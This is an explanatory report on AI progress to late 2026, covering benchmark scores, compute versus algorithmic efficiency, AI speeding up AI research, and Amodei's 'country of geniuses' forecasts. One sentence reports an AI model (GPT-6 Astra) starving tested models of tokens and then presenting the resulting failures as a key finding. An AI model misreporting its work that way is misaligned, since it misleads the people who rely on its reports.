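Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 academic questions written by specialists. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model got 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, according to Anthropic.

The rise is real but exaggerated. Phan and colleagues kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, so the first scores were bound to be low. Those models also answered without tools, whereas Fable 5.2 could use them. Scores are now close enough to the ceiling that mistakes in the answer key matter. The test's makers have issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October. Phan and colleagues had warned from the start that a high score would show expert-level knowledge on closed questions but not, by itself, an ability to do research.

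AI has most clearly gone beyond exam questions in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

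Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic puzzles are for any computer. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, followed in November. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

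Nobody had the answers to these problems, so these results aren't open to the standard complaint about benchmarks that models may have seen the answers in training. The results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that models had stopped improving in 2025. But they don't show how fast progress is, because nobody knows how hard an open problem is until somebody solves it, and companies choose which successes to announce.

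Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch AI's index, a record, and 164 on the software part, where it trailed Fable 5.1. The gap with mathematics is wider on work that calls for judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

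### More compute for each step

There is strong evidence that progress has not slowed, in the sense that improvement per year has held steady or increased, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that a given amount of compute still produces as much improvement as it used to.

All of these charts plot scores against dates, and the compute behind the leading models has grown over time. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year while the index rises 14 points a year. Each tenfold increase in compute then goes with a gain of about 23 points, but the third year's 14 points take 16 times as much compute as the first year's. The line stays straight only because companies keep spending more or finding better methods.

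This agrees with the scaling laws for pre-training and reinforcement learning, where equal gains need ever larger amounts of compute. A fairer question is whether each tenfold increase in compute still brings as much improvement as the last one. It can't be answered from public information, because companies rarely say how much compute they used and their methods improved at the same time.

### Better scores and useful work

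The claim that AI is steadily becoming more useful is the hardest one to test. Amodei partly conceded this to Patel in February 2026. He said his prediction that AI would soon write 90% of the lines of code had come true at Anthropic and some other companies, but he called this "a very weak criterion" for productivity. Doing 90% of a software engineer's whole job would be a much bigger step.

Epoch AI has tried to measure how useful AI is for its own work. In February 2026 one of its researchers tested whether AI could do his job, and the AI failed every task. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye ran a larger test with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the work by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average.

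Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, even though that result sounds like two-thirds of the way to automation. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the next versions and found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the ECI.

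This kind of usefulness may increase in jumps. A draft that meets 65% of the requirements and one that meets 90% both need a person to find and fix the mistakes, so an employer may notice little difference until a model gets the whole task right. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

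Models can help people long before they replace them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out four months apart. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own work to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the most direct evidence that newer models are more useful, but it comes from a single task whose result can be measured by timing the program.

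The sharpest challenge comes from data on how AI companies use their own models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares those data with a projection of METR horizons from ECI scores. The projection gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure for Google (about nine minutes). The OpenAI figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projection implies.

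The comparison isn't quite fair to the models. The projection runs well past the range where METR trusts its measurements, and an 80% threshold is very demanding for ordinary requests. If a quarter of those requests are impossible or too vague, no model could reach 80% at any task length. Still, a gap of more than a hundredfold is good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as three days of dependable office work.

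Ordinary users may hardly notice the improvement. Fable 5.2 produced the biggest recent jump on Epoch AI's index, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges that it isn't appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. He recommends it for unusually difficult, complex or long tasks.

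## How much of the progress comes from compute and how much from better methods?

Better methods have probably contributed more than bigger training runs to the progress of the past three years, although finding those methods took a lot of compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in a December 2026 essay that the recent growth in what models can do had come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that give the same ability for less compute. Ten months earlier, Amodei had told Patel that clever techniques don't matter very much.

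### Kaplan's figures

Kaplan's most surprising figure is that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, gave the same figure that day and later said it includes reinforcement learning.

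A budget of 10²⁶ operations is about 170 times Chinchilla's, but only about five times Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. It is enough to pre-train a model with 600 billion parameters on about 28 trillion tokens. Most outsiders had assumed that the best models of 2026 needed much more.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, describes Kaplan's argument that methods have improved so fast that a training run's total compute is now a much worse guide to a model's ability than its pre-training loss. He adds that as AI makes research more productive, a company might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one run, even without limiting the pace of its research. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement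 learning all need so much of it.

The essay also published the losses of Anthropic's own models and their scores on AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are some of the figures from February 2025 to November 2026:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
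| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model of November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These losses aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. The step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is another large gain that barely changes the loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan treats loss as a guide to the least a model can do, not the most.

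The table can't show how much of the improvement came from methods, because Kaplan didn't publish the compute behind each model. "Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the cost of training, says in a reply to backslashN that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and he uses 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for Fable 5. If he is right, Anthropic's best models may still come from its biggest runs.

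Kaplan also had a political reason to publish the figure. He was arguing against OpenAI's proposal to limit AI by its pre-training loss, and laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Anthropic has wanted a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June. Outsiders can't check the figure, though this motive doesn't make it wrong.

### Effective compute

Researchers measure better methods by the compute they save. They multiply the physical compute in a training run by an efficiency multiplier to get effective compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to calculate that they would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the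 new model.

The new methods therefore needed 3 × 10²⁵ operations to match what the old methods would have achieved with 10²⁶, a multiplier of about 3.3. More computation tripled effective compute and better methods multiplied it by another 3.3, for a tenfold increase overall.

An early measurement came from Amodei's team at OpenAI. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) calculated how much compute it took to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012. The amount halved every 16 months, so efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

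*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the statistical method behind Epoch AI's index to estimate that methods became about six times more efficient each year. The paper describes its estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

If a leading model in 2026 used five times GPT-4's compute, and methods improved sixfold a year for three years, effective compute would have grown about 1,080-fold, with a factor of 216 from methods and five from physical compute. That is roughly three tenfold increases, 2.3 of them from methods. Even if methods improved only threefold a year, as earlier estimates for language models suggested, they would account for two-thirds of the growth on this scale. Kaplan's word "dominated" looks fair on these numbers, unless the leading models used far more than the 10²⁶ operations assumed here.

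The sixfold figure, though, covers anything that raises a score without raising training compute, including better algorithms and better training text. A model also looks more efficient if it generates more reasoning before it answers, even though this uses more compute at inference.

The result also depends on the level of ability researchers choose as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that Hernandez and Brown's estimate could vary about tenfold depending on whether the target was easy or hard. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new methods seem to save little. If old methods could barely reach a hard target however much compute they used, new methods seem to account for almost all the progress.

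### Gains that appear only at scale

Most of the efficiency gain seems to come from very few inventions that save much more compute in large models than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed later improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models needed without them. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, which was smaller than their separate savings would suggest.

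Gundlach's team then compared methods at increasing scale. Replacing an older LSTM network with a transformer improved compute efficiency by a larger factor as scale increased, while many other changes gave about the same gain at every scale. With the scale-dependent gains included, the team could explain a nearly 7,000-fold improvement in efficiency, most of it from the transformer.

The transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows with scale. In Baidu's learning curves, by contrast, better designs lowered the loss without making the curve steeper.

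Gundlach and colleagues treat the change from the 2020 advice on model size to Chinchilla's as another gain that depends on scale. The table below uses the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to estimate how large the effect could be. The middle row is Gopher, and the other two rows apply the 2020 advice at about a hundredth of Gopher's compute and at about a hundred times as much.

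| Operations with the 2020 advice | Operations for the same loss with a balanced recipe | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 × 10²¹ | 4.4 × 10²¹ | 1.2 |
| 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²³ | 3.4 |
| 4.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 19 |

The discovery is the same in every row. A researcher with a small budget would hardly have noticed it, while a company training at the largest scale shown would have wasted about 95% of its compute without it. Anyone who measured the discovery's value at one scale would therefore badly misjudge its value at another.

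### Does this refute Amodei?

Taken literally, Amodei's claim that cleverness doesn't matter very much is wrong about the past few years, because better methods may have supplied most of the growth in effective compute. He knows about these gains, since his own team measured them in 2020, and in a January 2025 essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek he guessed that methods were improving about fourfold a year. There are a few ways to reconcile these gains with his thesis, but each requires a concession.

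The simplest account is that better methods multiply compute rather than replace it. A company with the same methods as a rival and ten times as many chips has ten times the effective compute. Amodei argued in the DeepSeek essay that companies respond to better methods by spending more on training, because a more capable model is worth so much. But on this account better methods count for as much as hardware, since a company whose methods are six times better can match a rival with six times its compute.

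A better defense is that labs need compute to find the methods. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 70 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at typical efficiency, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. One such run would use less than 2% of that. Serving customers takes a large part of the rest, but that still leaves room for many experiments.

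This explains how Kaplan can call compute important while reporting fairly modest training runs. Gains that appear only at scale strengthen the argument, because a lab without the compute for large experiments may never discover them. But the published scaling laws describe how a model improves with the compute used to train it. If most of the useful compute goes into experiments instead, those laws explain little of why one year's model is better than the previous year's.

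Amodei can also say that some of the gain comes from better data, which is one of his seven factors. Ho and colleagues' estimate would include that part under better methods, while he would count it as support for his thesis. Nobody outside the companies knows how large it is. Choosing which text to keep, or designing good tasks for reinforcement learning, also takes a lot of ingenuity. If that work counts as data, then ingenuity can matter a great deal under the thesis, as long as researchers apply it to the data and the objective.

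The evidence supports a narrower version of Amodei's thesis. Most individual improvements to the architecture seem to save little compute, as he would expect. The transformer is the big exception, and it needs a lot of compute to show its full advantage. Amodei was right to distrust most special techniques, but a researcher who ignored the transformer would have fallen far behind.

Even in chess and Go, which Sutton used to argue for computation, progress came from both hardware and algorithms. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 review by the researcher Katja Grace, which covered these games and several other fields. Grace found that algorithms had contributed roughly half as much as hardware in some fields and about as much in others.

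### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

AI now helps find better methods, and estimates of how much it helps rose steeply during 2026. In February, Amodei told Patel that coding models made Anthropic's work perhaps 15–20% faster overall. In June, he raised his estimate to 20–30%. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its earlier pace and attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI.

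Measures of coding are usually higher than measures of progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from 1.4 times its normal speed at the start of 2026 to 1.6 times by the spring. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. But those engineers still have to decide what to build and wait for experiments to finish.

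METR measured the models themselves, which avoids much of this problem. It spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

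The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous rate of progress, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) takes the redactions as a sign that the full case is stronger than the public one. That is reasonable, since METR saw the evidence, but outsiders can't check whether it rules out other explanations.

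A comment added in late 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models show no such jump in 2024, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. This idea fits METR's view that other causes mattered more at first, but it would need to explain why Anthropic's progress stayed so fast through 2026.

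Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the speed-up but attributes more of it to compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments. Counting the likely growth in research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to under 50%. This is plausible because Anthropic's overall spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, but the result assumes that the company expanded its experiments in step with the help it got from AI.

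If AI really has doubled Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

- **From progress to methods:** Training compute also contributes to progress, and it hasn't sped up. If methods used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
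- **From methods to labor:** Finding methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't speed up, the gain in labor has to be the square of the gain in methods. Allowing for a range of two to three times, that means four to nine times as much labor.
- **Harder discoveries:** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra's guess for today is about ten times.

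Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, and Cotra notes that this closely matches her estimate. The match is only weak confirmation of her estimate. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. If Tadepalli is right about compute, the researchers would also need a much smaller boost.

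Google DeepMind's evidence is more mixed. According to Decrypt, the company reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its capability index showed no significant speed-up. Yet in an interview published by The News International on November 29, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have meant newer models, or he may have been using the term loosely. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, but the October report may also have gone out of date quickly.

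### Would a shortage of compute stop the feedback?

Better AI could find better methods, which would produce better AI, and so on. If testing every idea takes a lot of compute, though, even millions of AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. A shortage of compute would almost certainly slow this feedback loop, but we can't tell from the published evidence whether it would stop the loop.

Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

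(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplies research labor by ten and compute stays fixed, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. With a hundred times as much labor, it becomes about 13 times as fast. The returns diminish but never reach zero, partly because the formula is built so that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. In reality, a team may reach a point where it has analyzed every result it has and can only wait for the next one.

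AI could also help labs learn more from each experiment by choosing experiments better. If a model designed them so well that a lab learned as much as before from half the compute, that would be like doubling its research compute, and by the formula above progress would be about 37% faster. The gain would have to hold for frontier training runs, though, which take far longer to give results than small experiments. The models' weak scores on TASTE are only loosely relevant here, because the models judged proposals without running experiments.

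Gains that appear only at scale are a harder problem for the feedback. Past methods would have improved less if training runs had not kept getting bigger. In Davidson's example, the 2026 methods had a multiplier of 3.3 when the company ran them on 2026 compute. On the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ operations, they might match what the old methods could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a multiplier of 2.5.

Davidson tests for runaway feedback by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Once AI does the research, progress accelerates if this ratio, *r*, is above one and fades if it is below. Going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers *r* by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.5 would fall to 1.1, which still means acceleration, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. Davidson thinks the real correction is small, because companies probably measure their gains every few months, before their compute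 has grown much.

He has asked AI companies to publish the figures needed to work out how large the correction is. The companies would need to train models with their newest methods on an earlier year's compute budget and compare the results with that year's scaling curve.

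## What is "a country of geniuses in a data center", and how near is it?

"A country of geniuses in a data center" is Amodei's phrase for millions of copies of an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work for weeks without supervision. No such system existed by December 2026. Companies could already run huge numbers of copies, and teams of AI agents could work for days on mathematics and programming. But the models were much weaker at work that a computer can't check, and it was unclear whether they could learn a job by doing it. Amodei most recently forecast that it would arrive in 2027 or 2028, and several other forecasters had given similar dates by November.

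### The definition

Amodei introduced the phrase in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about how AI could improve the world. He dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage, so he writes "powerful AI" instead. He means a model, probably similar to today's language models, with these properties:

- **Ability:** It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
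- **Tools:** It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials and direct experiments.
- **Autonomy:** It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and do it as a smart employee would, asking questions when necessary.
- **Body:** It has none, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
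- **Copies and speed:** The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- **Cooperation:** The copies can work on separate tasks or together, as people do.

Ability is the hardest of these to test. There is no Nobel Prize for programming or mathematics, and "most relevant fields" is open to interpretation. A model that outdid every living mathematician but wrote poor novels might or might not qualify. At an early 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei described the idea more modestly as "a country of genius remote workers", who can't do everything because the physical world restricts them.

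Amodei repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time as a warning. He asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser when 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. The adviser would want to know whether the new country was hostile, whether terrorists or a dictator could use it, and whether it would cause mass unemployment even if it was peaceful. Amodei thought a competent report would call the country possibly the most serious national security threat ever. Fortune led its coverage of the essay with that warning.

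The 50 million is an illustration, and Amodei doesn't derive it. The comparison with a country is also weak in one respect, because fifty million people have different educations and make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots. Adding a million copies may therefore not help catch a kind of error that the model consistently overlooks. Amodei partly allows for this in his definition by suggesting that a company might train some groups of copies for particular tasks.

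### Why there would be so many copies

The number of copies in the definition follows from the amount of compute that training takes. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so the same chips can generate tokens about three times as fast as they processed them during training.

Suppose a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days:

1. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips process about 3.9 million tokens a second.
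2. The same chips could generate three times as many, or about 11.6 million tokens a second.
3. If each copy generates 10 tokens a second, the chips can run about 1.2 million copies.

The model's size doesn't affect the answer. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the operations per token needed both to train the model and to run it, so the two effects cancel out.

Ten tokens a second is about 450 words a minute, or roughly ten times as fast as an ordinary typist, which is the bottom of Amodei's range. At 100 tokens a second, the same chips could run only about 116,000 copies. Running each copy faster leaves less compute for other copies, so running millions at 100 times human speed would take a much larger cluster than the one in this example.

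The calculation is also optimistic. It assumes that chips are as efficient at generating text as they are at training, but they are usually less efficient, because a model processes long stretches of text at once in training but has to write one token at a time. It leaves out the compute that copies use for reading, and working agents read a lot. It also leaves no chips for training the next model. On the other hand, a large company has many more chips than it uses for one training run.

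Memory could limit the number of copies even more. A running model stores a record of every token in its context, which is the text it can currently refer to. Suppose each token's record takes 100 kilobytes. A training run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days would use about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have about 2.6 million gigabytes of memory in total. Even if the model took up no space, each of the 1.2 million copies would have room for only about 22,000 tokens, or about 33 pages. If every copy needed a million tokens of context, the chips could hold only about 26,000 copies. Engineers can ease this limit by moving records to cheaper memory or by letting copies share the record of a document they have all read.

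Fifty million copies at 10 tokens a second would need about 43 such clusters. If one 90-day run costs about $140 million, running all those copies for 90 days would cost about $6 billion, less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Customers would pay about $156 billion for the same amount of text at the price of $40 per million output tokens given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That price includes Anthropic's profit, and Fable 5.2 may be larger than the model in the example, but the optimistic assumptions probably also explain some of the gap. At either figure, a company can run more copies by spending more, but this doesn't make each copy capable enough to count as a genius.

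### When does Amodei expect it?

Amodei has given dates in both essays and in several other places. Anthropic also gave dates in a February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit. The most recent forecast is in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay calling for faster lawmaking.

| Date | Forecast | Period it implies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Could come as early as 2026, or take much longer | 2026 at the earliest |
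| February 2025 | Possibly by 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | 2026–2030 |
| Early 2025 | Two, three or maybe four years, with 70–80% confidence | 2027–2029 |
| January 2026 | A decent chance in one to two years, a very strong chance in the next few | 2027 or 2028, perhaps a little later |
| February 2026 | About even odds within one to three years, 90% within ten | 2027 to early 2029, or 2036 at the outside |
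| June 2026 | Likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has kept moving back, staying about a year or two away since October 2024, but his wording has become stronger. In 2024 he wrote that it "could" come that soon, and in June 2026 he called that likely if the trend continued. His main window hasn't moved much, since his forecasts from early 2025 and February 2026 both point to roughly 2027 to 2029, although he was less confident in the later one.

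In February, Amodei told Patel that the country of geniuses hadn't arrived ("We don't have that now") and that everyone in Washington would know if it had. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if his timing was off by a year or two.

AI can reach a predicted level of ability without having the effects people expect. In 2023, Amodei predicted that within about three years it would be hard to tell a model from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had happened, but he had expected a model that good to automate large parts of office work.

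Other forecasts from November 2026 are similar, though each is about something slightly different. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is at least as demanding as Amodei's standard for ability. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. Minimal AGI is less demanding than Amodei's standard because it requires only the abilities of a typical person.

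This agreement carries some weight, especially since two of the groups had recently expected later dates. But it carries less than independent forecasts would, because everyone is looking at much the same evidence. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up one company's research, and such estimates are very uncertain, as METR's wide range for Anthropic shows.

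A deliberate slowdown, like the one Amodei called for in September, could also delay all these dates, though Anthropic was still speeding up.

### How much of it exists already?

AI agents have come closest to Amodei's description in mathematics, where they can work together for days and a computer can check the result. The best example is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long. Since 2024, a group led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The group expected the work to take several years.

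A team of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" and confirmed that the proof assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

Claude worked largely on its own, but people made several important contributions. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, occasionally told the agents what to prioritize. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* quotes two of his messages, including "Push Mazur to be done soon." The agents also followed three mathematicians' 1995 explanation of Wiles's argument, so they didn't have to find their own approach to the proof.

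Peng's group at Columbia University had also built the platform that the agents used to coordinate. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) explains that the platform breaks a theorem into small statements and tracks which ones depend on which. Earlier attempts without it had failed because the agents lost track of these dependencies and duplicated each other's work. That is a serious problem for a country of geniuses, since the same models failed until people gave them a better way to organize.

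By November, a newer model needed less help. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with 1,000 agents running an early version of that model, without Prove2Me or a researcher steering them. One agent led the other 999, and they claimed tasks and exchanged notes through an ordinary shared database. They finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens, and the proof was a seventh as long.

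However, the agents started with the final theorem, 59 milestones leading to it, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas the first team had already proved. Choosing the milestones is a large part of planning a proof, so the experiment is good evidence that 1,000 agents can organize the work once they have an outline, but weaker evidence that they can write the outline.

The experiment also gives a more realistic idea of how fast an agent works. A third of the first run's 6 billion tokens is about 2 billion, or roughly 19 tokens a second for each agent. That is close to the speed in the calculation above, and the output would cost about $80,000 at Fable 5.2's price. But a team of 1,000 is still less than a thousandth the size of the country Amodei describes. Even this team was too large to share a single machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents, so the engineers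 gave each agent its own.

Formalizing a proof is also different from discovering one, and Wiles had already discovered this one. Other AI systems proved new theorems in 2026, so it is no longer clear that AI lacks the ability to invent in mathematics. Experts have quickly got used to such results. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, remarked that the Fermat result had "hardly caused a stir" a week after Anthropic announced it.

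Programming shows a similar mixture of long independent work and human direction. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a project of about 535,000 lines of code, to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. According to Engineer's Codex, GitHub used agents to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the directing and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. In both cases the agents had an existing program to work from, so their work was much easier to specify and check than a new product would have been.

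There is less evidence for the other fields on Amodei's list. Anthropic reports that before release, its newest models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. These results are impressive, but Anthropic chose them, and they don't show how often the models fail. Judgment is a known weakness, as the results on choosing between research proposals suggest. In Epoch AI's tests of ordinary office work, no model met the standard expected of an employee.

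Tool use is also incomplete. Amodei told Patel in February that unreliable computer use was one thing holding back deployment, although scores on OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary software, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. The agents in the November Fermat experiment had only a command line and a file editor, with no internet access. Those tools were enough for a Lean proof, but most remote workers need more.

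### Can a model learn a job by doing it?

Patel's main doubt about the country of geniuses is that models don't learn on the job. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. A model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he couldn't coach it to improve as he would a person. He still hires people even for tasks that involve only reading and writing text, which ought to suit a language model. He doubts that AI will change the world very much if it never learns on the job.

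Amodei replied that coding agents already manage without it. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context and start work. Customers rarely complain to him that Claude hasn't been at the company long enough. Patel pointed out that programming is unusual because so much of what a worker needs to know is written down in the code, while most of what an editor knows about making a podcast funny isn't written down anywhere.

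Amodei thought two abilities that models already have might be enough for the country of geniuses, or for most of it. One is the broad knowledge and skill that a model gains from pre-training and RL, which already covers far more subjects than any person knows. The other is learning from context, which he described as a slightly weaker and shorter-lived version of human learning on the job. A person would need days or weeks to read a context of a million tokens. He also thought there was a good chance that researchers would solve continual learning within a year or two.

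A person reading 250 words a minute would take about 50 hours to read a million tokens. At that rate, six months of full-time work, or around 1,000 hours, would require a context of about 20 million tokens. An agent writing 19 tokens a second, as in the Fermat experiment, would fill a million-token context in about 15 hours, even without reading anything. To work for weeks, it has to discard some of its context or summarize what it has done.

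Summaries lose information that can matter a great deal. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, fell sharply when the model had to rely on its own notes. The games in that test are short compared with a job. The result supports both men, since it shows how well a model can learn within its context and how much it can lose when the context isn't preserved.

Amodei called longer context an engineering problem, not a research problem. The company has to train the model on longer texts and then find room for all the stored records when it runs. Patel was skeptical because context lengths had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, but much more slowly after that. He also cited reports that models used very long contexts badly. Amodei suggested that this can happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then lets customers use longer ones.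 That is plausible, but longer contexts would still mean that fewer copies of the model fit on the same chips.

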